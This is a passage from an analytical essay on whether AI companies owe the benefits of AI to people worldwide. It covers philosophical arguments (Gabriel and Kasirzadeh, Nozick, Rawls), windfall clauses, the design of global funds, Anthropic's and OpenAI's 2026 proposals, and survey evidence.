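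The Central Claim also does not require equal shares. In the earlier table, the group abroad gained nothing when the home country kept its growth, and the Central Claim counts against that arrangement. But raising the group from 2 units to 3 might satisfy the claim, if one unit is a significant benefit, whereas a global difference principle would require 6. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not specify an amount, and they allow inventors to receive more than other people. They reject only the idea that anyone has a moral right to keep all the benefits.

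Both of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of AI they are writing about, though the paper says it gives their own views. Their jobs don't make the arguments any better or worse, but the conclusion does leave companies a lot of freedom. They say ordinary sales can sometimes meet the duty, as long as high prices don't keep people out. A company might then satisfy much of the Central Claim by selling AI cheaply around the world and keeping the profit. But they doubt that markets will be enough for a technology as important as AI, partly because so many places lack the infrastructure to run it.

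### Four arguments that don't depend on who made the technology

The five arguments differ in whom they cover and in how far they go:

| Argument | Who has a claim | Does it stop at a threshold? | Could a defender of the domestic limit accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People whose basic rights are unfulfilled | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficence | Anyone whom others could help greatly at little cost | No | Yes, as a duty separate from distributive justice |
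| Circumstances of birth | People with worse prospects because of where they were born | No | Not as a claim of justice |
| Global tree of knowledge | Everyone, or everyone who contributes | No | Yes, if it asks for a fair return instead of equal shares |
| Global economic institutions | People living under an unjust world economy | It depends on the principle of justice | Only in its weaker versions |

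The human rights argument is the most familiar. If people need a technology to secure their basic rights, whoever controls it may have to provide it when their own governments fail to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think most people need AI for this yet. But they expect the content of the rights to grow as technology makes better health care and education possible. Rawls could agree, since his target for assistance can rise too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that once everyone's rights are secure, the argument doesn't require any further sharing.

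Their argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. It needs only the principle that if you can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you should, which is milder than the view that people must always do whatever has the best results.

Building advanced AI is expensive, however. They reply that we should measure the cost against the benefit, which could be vast. This makes the milder principle much more demanding. If a company could give the world $100 billion worth of benefits by giving up $10 billion, that relatively small cost might still ruin the company. A better reply is that the company has already paid to build the model, and letting more people use it costs much less. That works for a model that already exists, though the company still needs enough income to build the next one.

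A company's duty to share also doesn't necessarily give other people a claim to what it has. A rich woman may have a duty to give to charity without any particular charity having a right to her money. Similarly, the argument from beneficence may show that a company would be wrong to share nothing, but it doesn't show that each person in the world has a claim against the company. So Nagel and Blake can accept the argument without changing their minds about distributive justice.

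The argument from circumstances of birth resembles Caney's. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to cause this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the remedy should be technology instead of money because access to technologies like electricity shapes people's opportunities for a long time afterwards, and because rich countries are not transferring enough money anyway. Nagel would agree that the difference is arbitrary but deny that it is unjust. He could still accept a weaker version of the argument, in which unfairness gives people some moral reason to help.

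The argument from global economic institutions draws on Beitz, Cohen and Sabel, and others who think the world economy needs its own principles of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't have to choose among those principles, because they think the world economy fails even the less demanding ones. About 650 million people are hungry, and poor nutrition has stunted the growth of 150 million children. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they hold that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system shares the responsibility for changing it, and that the powerful may have to do more. This is a duty to correct injustice, so it would end if the world economy became just, however much some people still gained from AI.

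All four arguments would apply to a fortune from shipping almost as well as to one from AI, except that technology may be an especially good way to help. They are strongest for people who are badly off. A poor farmer in Malawi can appeal to all four. A comfortable accountant in Lisbon has her basic rights, was lucky in her place of birth, and probably benefits from the world economy. Beneficence would give companies some reason to share with her, but not a very pressing one. The Central Claim covers everyone, including her, and the case for including her depends mostly on the argument about knowledge.

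### Inherited knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe human knowledge as a tree with two kinds of branches. One is the historical stock of everything earlier generations worked out. The other is the work people do today to use, maintain and extend that stock.

Their argument from inherited knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody could have built modern AI without the historical stock. Computers, for example, rely on logic that Leibniz and Boole developed long before there were computers to use it.
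2. Science is a practice that continues across generations, and its norms require those who take from common knowledge to add to it in turn.
3. AI companies take part in this practice and gain a great deal from it.
4. They therefore owe something back.
5. With a technology this important, publishing research is not enough, and companies should also make sure that everyone benefits materially.

They give two reasons for the last step. The first is that publishing everything about a dangerous technology could help people misuse it, so it may be safer to share useful services instead. The second is that future science depends on people's health and education. They cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so.

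But the last step of the argument is still the weakest, because companies that owe a debt to science as a practice can repay it by helping the practice continue. The "lost Einsteins", people who might have become inventors if they had had the chance, are a good reason to pay for schools in Malawi, and perhaps for children's health care, but a weak reason to pay for an old man's cataract operation there, however much he needs it.

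Beitz's argument about oil and minerals does not extend to old knowledge such as Boole's logic. No living person created that logic, so perhaps everyone has an equal claim to it, but Beitz's argument also depends on some people going without. When one country burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can burn it, whereas an AI company that uses Boole's logic leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

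A company can keep people from using what it adds by keeping its methods secret or patenting them. The inheritance matters most here, because a company that wants to exclude everyone else can't say that it made the technology entirely by itself. That is a good answer to anyone who claims all the value of an AI model, but it doesn't settle who should have the value the company didn't create.

### Benefits nobody asked for

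The best-known objection to debts of this kind comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that your neighbours find a public address system and start a programme of entertainment. You and the 364 other adults are each assigned one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you enjoy it. After 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, since you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts.

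He adds that someone who throws books into your house can't then demand payment for them, even if you like the books. It would be stranger still for a third person to demand it. He concludes that although we all benefit from language and institutions that long-forgotten people created, we do not owe a "general floating debt" that present society can collect.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that Nozick was talking about debts that others may enforce, so companies might still have a moral duty to give something back. This understates his objection, because Nozick argues both that such obligations are not automatically enforceable and that the neighbours' scheme creates no obligation in the first place. He allows that someone might find a better principle of fairness, but thinks it would be too complicated to justify using force.

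Nozick's later work fits their reply better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to think that ethics has several layers, and that a society may compel people only to respect one another's rights against interference. This would leave room for a duty of gratitude or fair return that nobody may enforce. Such a duty would support voluntary sharing by companies but not an international tax.

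Their other reply is more convincing. The listener at the window benefits more or less passively, whereas AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to make something they can sell. The neighbours' case would be more like this one if you recorded all their broadcasts and sold the recordings for $50,000. You could then hardly complain that they forced the benefit on you, or that it wasn't worth the effort of doing your share. Most people would probably think you owed your neighbours something.

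But you would owe it to the neighbours who made the broadcasts. Someone in another town who had never heard of them would have no claim, and if all the broadcasters had died, it would be unclear whom you should pay. Active use is therefore a good answer to Nozick for living contributors, but a weaker one for the inherited stock, because most of the people who built it are dead. The living do maintain some of it through their taxes and work in libraries and universities, but that part of the debt falls under the argument about present contributions.

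### Are contributors already paid?

AI companies depend on teachers, miners, electricity workers and taxpayers in many countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone who contributes, even indirectly, should get something in return.

An obvious objection is that those who contribute to the technology already share in the gains. The miner earns wages, the power company is paid for its electricity, and the government collects taxes. Nozick describes an economy in which each person works like a miniature firm, buying from some people and selling to others. If all the exchanges are voluntary, he sees no further question about how to divide the product.

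Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that many contributors don't get a fair return. This is surely true of some miners, but giving a little money to everyone in the world, including the miners' employers, would be an odd remedy for low pay.

Their answer is better for contributions that nobody pays for. AI companies train models on huge amounts of text, pictures and other data, much of it from people who received nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these people have so little bargaining power because any one person's data adds very little value once a company has everyone else's.

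Suppose a million people wrote the text used to train a model worth $1 billion, and that removing any one person's text would reduce its value by $10. If the model's owner paid each writer $10, it would pay $10 million in total, or 1 percent of the model's value. Yet if all the text were removed, there would be no model. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about recordings of brain activity. Recordings from tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable AI system, even though no one person's recordings could support one alone.

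Paying each contributor for the difference they make can therefore leave nearly all the value of the pooled data with the company. This is a serious problem for the claim that contributors have already had their share. But it doesn't follow that they should get the other $990 million, because the model would also be worthless without its chips or its engineers. When several things are each indispensable, we need another principle to divide the value they produce together. Nozick would leave the division to bargaining, but people whose text a company has already copied never had a chance to bargain.

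In *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits*, Vargas-Machado and Roncancio Bedoya (2025) take as a model the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement under which companies that use a country's plants or other genetic material are supposed to share the benefits with those who provide it. They would extend the idea to communities that supply data for AI. They acknowledge that monitoring under the protocol has been weak and that some multinational companies have not complied.

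They also describe a network in India that lets people share their financial records with lenders. By their figures, it has helped 9.7 million customers borrow about $15.9 billion. These customers get something in return for their data, though they have to repay the loans. A similar arrangement would be much harder to make for text that companies have already collected from across the internet.

### Does everyone contribute?

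A rule that rewards contributors leaves out people who contribute nothing to the technology, such as the fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider. One way to include them is to claim that humanity owns the earth's resources in common, but that claim applies more to minerals and fuel than to knowledge.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's more practical answer is that nobody can trace all the contributions, so it is best to make sure that everyone benefits. This makes sense when we can't tell who contributed. If 95 of the 100 people in a village helped to build a well and nobody knows which 95, it seems right to let all 100 use it. It makes less sense when we know that someone contributed little or nothing. A newborn baby has contributed nothing to AI, and a fisher who has never been online may have contributed next to nothing. For children, they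 appeal instead to the need to invest in the future of knowledge, which brings back the earlier problem about repaying a practice.

Contribution is also an awkward basis for helping the poor. The philosopher John Broome argues that stronger claims should be satisfied more than weaker ones. If claims depend on contribution, a professor in California who invented a widely used training method has a stronger claim than a village teacher in Malawi. If companies paid people strictly according to their contributions, much of the money might go to countries that are already rich.

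The argument from inherited knowledge could include everyone, but it is hard to show from it that companies owe each person anything, while the argument from present contributions establishes a real claim for only some people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't expect any one argument to be enough and rely on all five together. That works well for the farmer in Malawi, but for the accountant in Lisbon, the best remaining reason may be that she has probably written something that ended up in the training data.

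Defenders of the domestic limit could accept much of this, since a return for a contribution isn't an egalitarian share. Miller lets nations keep gains that come from their own conduct, but shared knowledge is a reason to think that part of an AI windfall has other sources. Sangiovanni could treat open science as one of the goods that countries sustain together. If so, foreigners might have claims on much more of a rich country's income than the 5 units out of 100 in the earlier example. Nagel would still say that none of this entitles foreigners to equality.

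### What inventors can claim

Boole's logic has been available to everyone since the nineteenth century, but only a few groups have built advanced AI, so the common inheritance can't explain that difference. The inventors' effort and skill explain part of it, and many people think effort deserves a reward. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that people may have a claim to what they achieve through voluntary effort, but point out that luck matters too. The discovery of penicillin, for example, depended on a stray Petri dish.

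Effort is a better argument for engineers than for shareholders, most of whom have invented nothing. Investors can appeal to risk instead. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to build a new kind of AI, and only one succeeds and earns $12 billion. The winner makes a profit of $11 billion, but each company's expected profit at the start was only $0.2 billion, because a one in ten chance of $12 billion is worth $1.2 billion on average. A 10 percent levy on the winner's revenue would reduce that average to $1.08 billion, and the attempt would still make sense. At 20 percent it would be $0.96 billion, less than the $1 billion each company spends, so nobody should invest.

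This is a good argument against a levy that is too high, but it doesn't show that investors have a right to keep everything. If the winner could expect to earn $60 billion, a levy of half would still leave the companies with an average return of $3 billion on a $1 billion investment. The larger the expected gains, the more a society can share without discouraging the investment that produces them.

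Incentives also complicate the stories about forceps and seat belts. The Chamberlens profited by keeping their design secret. A modern patent would have required them to publish it in return for a limited monopoly, which might have saved many lives even if they had never given anything away. Volvo made its money from cars and could give away one safety feature fairly cheaply, whereas an AI company's model may be its whole business.

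Nozick defends a stronger right, which depends on neither effort nor incentives. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can get. The researcher may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the drug would not exist without him and so he has taken nothing that others would otherwise have had.

But Nozick suggests a time limit on patents, based roughly on how long independent discovery would have taken. If somebody else would have invented the drug a few years later, a permanent patent would eventually make people worse off than they would have been without the first inventor. Palfijn's case shows that independent invention can happen.

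This gives common knowledge a role in Nozick's own theory. The more an invention depends on ideas that everyone already has, the sooner someone else is likely to make it, and the shorter the inventor's exclusive right should be. If several AI companies would have reached the same result within a year of one another, the first should get about a year of protection. Foreigners would then gain from competition, but they would not receive a share of the company's profits. Secrecy is harder for Nozick to deal with, because he has no obvious reason to make an inventor publish.

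### The right to share in scientific advancement

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, recognizes both sides of this dispute. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and its second protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific, literary and artistic work (quoted in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann, *The Right to Science*).

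According to PBS's *How science became a human right*, the American Declaration of Human Rights recognized a right to science a few months before the Universal Declaration did. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that Latin American delegates supported the Universal Declaration's provision because they thought economic development required access to science. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration, saw science as part of humanity's common heritage. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, includes a similar right. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council, people usually discuss the right to science on its own, although the Universal Declaration and the covenant both link it to culture and to the protection of authors.

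The two paragraphs of Article 27 seem to conflict. If a company can set any price for a medicine, many people won't share in the benefits, but if everyone can copy it for free, the inventors may earn nothing. The article does not say that authors must have a monopoly, however, so compulsory licences like those Buchanan and colleagues propose could satisfy both paragraphs, provided patent owners were fairly compensated. It is also unclear how far the second paragraph protects AI companies, since it refers to the person who is the author, and shareholders are not authors.

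Neither paragraph of Article 27 settles how much people in one country can claim from another. The article gives the right to everyone, but governments may be responsible mainly for the people they govern. Nagel and Miller could accept the right on those terms, along with duties abroad when a government can't secure it by itself. "Share in" also doesn't mean "share equally". A hospital patient shares in the benefits of an AI model when it helps to diagnose her illness, even if she receives none of the company's profits. The right therefore supports access to the technology more strongly than it supports dividing the profits.

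## Windfall clauses and global funds

A right to share in scientific progress may entitle a patient in Malawi to a diagnosis, but not to a share of a company's profits. A company could give her a claim to those profits by promising to share them. If the promise is legally binding, she can be paid before anyone settles whether justice requires equal shares across borders. Rawls and Nagel could both accept such a promise, since neither thinks it wrong to share more than justice requires.

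The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a promise of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could honour the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal standard. Bostrom thought the promise would cost firms almost nothing, because hardly any would ever reach the ceiling.

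He also imagined a version for states. If one country's output exceeded, say, 90 percent of the world's, it would share the excess evenly with everyone. This challenges the domestic limit much more directly, since the government would be giving away income that its own poorer citizens could claim.

### What a firm would owe

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned the suggestion into a detailed proposal. Under it, a firm has a windfall when its annual profits before income tax reach about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A share of world output is a better trigger than a fixed sum, because a trillion-dollar profit might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

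The rates work like income tax brackets, so each higher rate applies only to profits above its threshold. In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
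| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under 10 percent of its profits that year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco made enough profit to exceed the first bracket, and the researchers found no company in history that had reached the third. The 1 percent rate is partly meant to get firms used to paying. It is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

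Sharing $488 billion among 10 billion people, roughly the number expected in 2060, would give them about $49 each. Sharing it among only the poorest billion would give them $488 each. That is more than the $270 each that Pogge hoped to raise for the same number of people with his resource levy, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.

### Why directors could lawfully sign

Directors who sign a windfall clause are promising money that would otherwise go to shareholders, so shareholders might sue. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many of the largest American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts generally defer to directors' business judgment and let companies give to charity, on the theory that generosity brings goodwill. But the gifts must be reasonable, and the courts have used the tax deduction limit for corporate giving, which is 10 percent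 of taxable income, as a guide. A firm with profits much larger than those in the example would owe more than 10 percent.

The reply is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, though investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options were probably reasonable at the time, even though they look absurdly generous in hindsight.

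Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the windfall in the example by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay and arrive at an expected cost of about $649 million. That is some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual way to discount at 10 percent, gives about $1.08 billion.)

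The argument is sound for a distant and unlikely windfall, but it weakens as the windfall gets closer. If a firm gave itself a 20 percent chance of the same profits within ten years, the expected cost by the same method would be about $340 billion, and directors would need to show very large benefits from goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as urgent because firms will be less willing to sign once they can see a windfall coming. Firms that signed early would be fairly safe from lawsuits, because shareholders would normally have only three years from the signing to sue.

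### Who would receive the money

The proposal is much less definite about recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues take a global fund as the sensible default, but they leave open whether each state should get an equal amount, whether the money should follow population, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner. They sketch three possible funds:

- A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good per dollar.
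- A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary.
- An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI for widely accepted aims, such as the United Nations' development goals.

These designs reflect different ideas of what people are owed. The first follows equal moral consideration and could spend nearly everything in the poorest countries. Under the second, the accountant in Lisbon and the farmer in Malawi are equal owners. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people in richer countries might object to the first fund if they got nothing from it, and suggest that the fund could guarantee every country a fixed annual amount. This would make it easier to defend politically but would move money away from those who need it most.

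Who controls the fund also matters. Managers could come from several countries, and the rules could forbid them to approve grants that mainly benefit their own. A colonial case shows why such rules are useful. The mining company Union Minière made enormous profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no standing to accept the money themselves.

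The second sketch has lasted the longest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, began planning a fund in which everyone on earth would own a share. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the income would go first to the most economically vulnerable people and eventually guarantee a minimum income for all. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

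Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, argues for this global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. If AI comes to do much of the work that people now do for wages, she says, countries that depend on exporting cheap labour could lose their main source of income and have no AI companies to tax. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, she bases everyone's claim partly on the shared knowledge behind AI. But her argument about lost wages doesn't need that premise, because people who lose their jobs to machines will need another source of income whoever invented the machines.

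She wants the dividend to be a legal entitlement. Alaska can cut the dividend it pays residents from oil revenue when its budget is tight, whereas tribal law protects the casino profits paid to members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. A global fund would have no legislature or tribal council behind it, so someone would first have to create the law that protects its beneficiaries.

The dividend is still a plan. The Windfall Trust now describes itself as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI, and its recent work consists mostly of research and policy tools. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, for example, offers governments a starting point for planning their response to economic disruption. Such work may be more useful in the next few years than a fund with no money, but it does not resolve the original question of a global owner.

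### Resources, access or money

Cash is only one way to share the gains. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes. Countries and companies can share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. They can share access to finished systems, through lower prices or open models. Or they can share the financial proceeds, through cash transfers, stakes in AI companies or a global development fund.

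Sharing resources does more to free a country from foreign suppliers than sharing access or money. But money is the safest of the three to share, because a cash payment, unlike the weights of a powerful model, can't spread a dangerous capability.

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, making special efforts redundant. The main actors may have no interest in cooperating. Wider access may increase the risk of misuse or speed up a race between developers. Leading states may hold back whatever they consider strategic. And a powerful state may use the benefits to put pressure on weaker ones, for example by offering computing power in return for support on an unrelated issue. Such pressure would defeat the purpose for a country that wanted independence. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for basic digital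 infrastructure, while governments discuss the more ambitious ones in a permanent forum.

The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper of December 2025, combines redistribution of economic gains and transfer of technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The combination is reasonable, since people in poor countries would also suffer from misuse. But if only the countries that own the technology decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share, they can use safety as an excuse to keep a commercial lead. The framework is a proposal to governments and doesn't commit any of them to pay.

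In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a more concrete plan. A global fund would collect money and equipment from governments and companies, and use them to give poorer countries computing power, data and training. The fund was still a proposal in February 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion, less than 1 percent of the payment in the 2060 example. It would depend on voluntary contributions, but unlike a windfall clause, it could start before any company made enormous profits.

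### Would firms gain by signing?

O'Keefe and colleagues give firms several selfish reasons to sign a windfall clause. It could attract idealistic researchers, please customers and make governments less inclined to impose heavy taxes or seize the company. These benefits would start at signing, and the firm might never have to pay. But the benefits are hard to measure, and a firm could get many of them from a much cheaper gesture.

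Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use a mathematical model to look for a stronger reason. In the model, several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each decides how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The fastest firm wins, but if it has been too careless, a disaster may destroy the prize for everybody.

How careful the winner is depends on its lead over the second-placed firm, Δ, and on "enmity", *e*, which measures how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0 means the firm doesn't mind losing, and an enmity of 1 means it considers losing as bad as disaster. When all firms know one another's strength, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 percent.

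Under a windfall clause, the winner must give away a share τ of the prize. The firms may not care much for the causes that receive it, so the model includes a second kind of enmity, *d*, towards the donations. The clause multiplies the original enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). Firms then mind coming second less, so they take more care. The table applies the formula with *d* at 0.2. A payoff of 1 would mean certain victory with no disaster and nothing given away.

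| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Even the winner does better after pledging half the prize, because it is much more likely to survive and keep the other half. In a standard case with two firms, Bova and colleagues find that both gain on average from pledging everything, as long as they consider the donations at most 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous.

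These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which today would mean Chinese companies as well as American ones. The model also assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A leader already certain to avoid disaster would gain nothing by signing, and would be worse off if it valued the profits it gave away less than those it kept. The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would take only about 10 percent of the profits in their example. In the table, a pledge of that size hardly improves safety, so a clause would have to take several times as much to change how firms behave.

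The model also gives little reason to expect that foreigners would benefit. Firms are more willing to sign when they like where the money goes, and a firm might much prefer its founder's favourite research institute to a fund for strangers abroad. Funding either would make the race safer, so a clause can serve its purpose in the model without sending any money to Malawi.

### Making a powerful firm pay

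A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simplest ways of doing so. A clause can count the profits of subsidiaries, so moving money between them wouldn't reduce what the firm owes. If a firm sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the price would count as profit, and the firm would owe a share of it under the clause. Yelizarova is less confident, because firms can also reinvest profits or time them to stay below a threshold. She thinks the original clause is probably not enough without tighter definitions and outside pressure.

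A deeper problem is that a company earning several percent of world output could outspend any fund in court, or influence the people who write and enforce the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the fund an ownership stake, making the firm pay both sides' lawyers, and giving the fund access to any AI that would help the firm win its case. These measures would help in an ordinary dispute but, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, they depend on courts still having final authority.

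A government can obstruct a windfall clause as much as a firm can. The clause is a private contract, so it cannot stop a state from taxing the windfall first. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one. In practice the host government would decide, and its voters would gain from keeping the money at home. The American export-control order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two AI models almost at once. A government prepared to do that might also try to stop a company from sending a tenth of its profits abroad. The foreign beneficiaries could complain that the government had interfered with a contract. That complaint is serious even for people who deny that foreigners can claim equal shares, but the beneficiaries would probably have to make it in that government's own courts.

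As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest early precedent was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025, which shows that a company's early promise may mean little if outsiders cannot enforce it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes windfall mechanisms as serious proposals worth exploring through pilots, but does not commit to them.

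Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets out a more recent plan. In October the company said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. On the simplest reading, if the company tripled in value, the board could make four additions, bringing the fund's stake to 13 percent. The share given away rises with the company's success, as it does under a windfall clause, but giving can begin before profits reach 1 percent of world output.

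Anthropic's proposed fund differs from a windfall clause in who can enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside body that could sue for the money, whereas Anthropic would own the fund and its board would decide on any additions. The company mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", but doesn't explicitly prioritise either American-style labour-market disruption or poverty abroad. In late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the company had not settled who would benefit or how the fund would be governed. So far, nobody abroad has a claim to any part of it.

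### Shares before the windfall

Anthropic's plan uses shares instead of a promise of future profits, and many critics of the windfall clause would prefer that approach. The table compares the clause with a 5 percent stake in the same firm. The figures are based on world output of $120 trillion, roughly its present size, and ignore taxes.

| Annual profits | Owed under the illustrative clause | Profits belonging to a 5% stake |
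|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $25 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $60 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | $120 billion |

A 5 percent stake in a company is worth more than the windfall clause until the company's profits pass about $1.5 trillion. The difference matters if AI enriches a dozen firms instead of one. Twelve companies with profits of $500 billion each would together earn 5 percent of world output, but they would owe less than $46 billion in total under the clause. A fund with a 5 percent stake in each would have a claim on $300 billion of their profits.

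Shares are also harder to evade, because a shareholder has a legal right from the start that a firm can't shrink by keeping its profits just below a threshold. Shares may carry votes too, which would give the public some control as well as income. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy stakes in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote and a dividend. They see the attraction but list serious obstacles. Meaningful stakes would be very expensive, and company boards often have defences that block anyone who acquires more than 10 or 15 percent. If governments simply took the shares, owners would call it expropriation. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports that some participants in its American discussions objected to government stakes in leading AI companies.

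It is also hard to know which shares to buy. Yelizarova points out that the gains could go to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or ordinary companies that automate their work. A fund that bought only AI developers might miss most of the gains. A broad fund would avoid this problem but would need far more capital.

Bostrom has since moved towards ownership too. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that private companies develop the most advanced AI while people around the world invest in them. The model would also allow extra taxes, such as an additional 10 percent on incomes above a trillion dollars. Investment would spread the gains beyond one country, but only to people with savings. The farmer in Malawi can't buy shares, and the taxes would go to another country's government.

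Giving people shares they can sell is risky. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia handed its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a small group became extremely rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a more stable economy. A global fund could avoid the problem by paying each person an income from shares that no one can sell. Beneficiaries would have less freedom than ordinary owners, but a family short of cash could not sell its future income.

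### What people say they want

The legitimacy of a fund meant to belong to everyone depends partly on what people around the world think of it. In 2026 the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in decisions about AI, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 46 percent of respondents chose the shared knowledge behind AI as the reason for sharing its wealth, and 64 percent would serve the poorest regions first.

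The survey is a useful first look, but it is weak evidence. It averages only about 16 people per country, far too few to compare Kenyans with Canadians. Even a random sample of the same total size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and this online sample is not random. It leaves out people without internet access, many of whom live in the regions that respondents wanted to help first. One of the survey's partners was also founded to promote a global fund. And people find it easier to be generous with a hypothetical fortune than with their own taxes, so the 64 percent may include many who would vote to keep a real windfall at home.

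The two answers can also conflict, because a claim based on shared knowledge is no larger for someone who is poor. A fund could respect both by giving everyone an equal entitlement and paying the poorest first. But in the 2060 example, the fund would have $49 a year for each person, and it would have to choose from the start how to distribute it. It could pay the poorest billion $488 each and ask everyone else to wait, perhaps indefinitely, or it could pay everyone $49, which would do little for any of them.

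## National AI wealth funds and the claim that citizens come first

Even an enormous windfall gives each person very little when it is split equally among everyone alive. A fund for one rich country can pay each recipient far more. In 2026, American companies and politicians proposed several funds of this kind. Supporters often say that AI should benefit all of humanity, but the funds they propose would pay Americans.

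### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI published policy proposals for the arrival of very powerful AI on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as early ideas for discussion. One proposal is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

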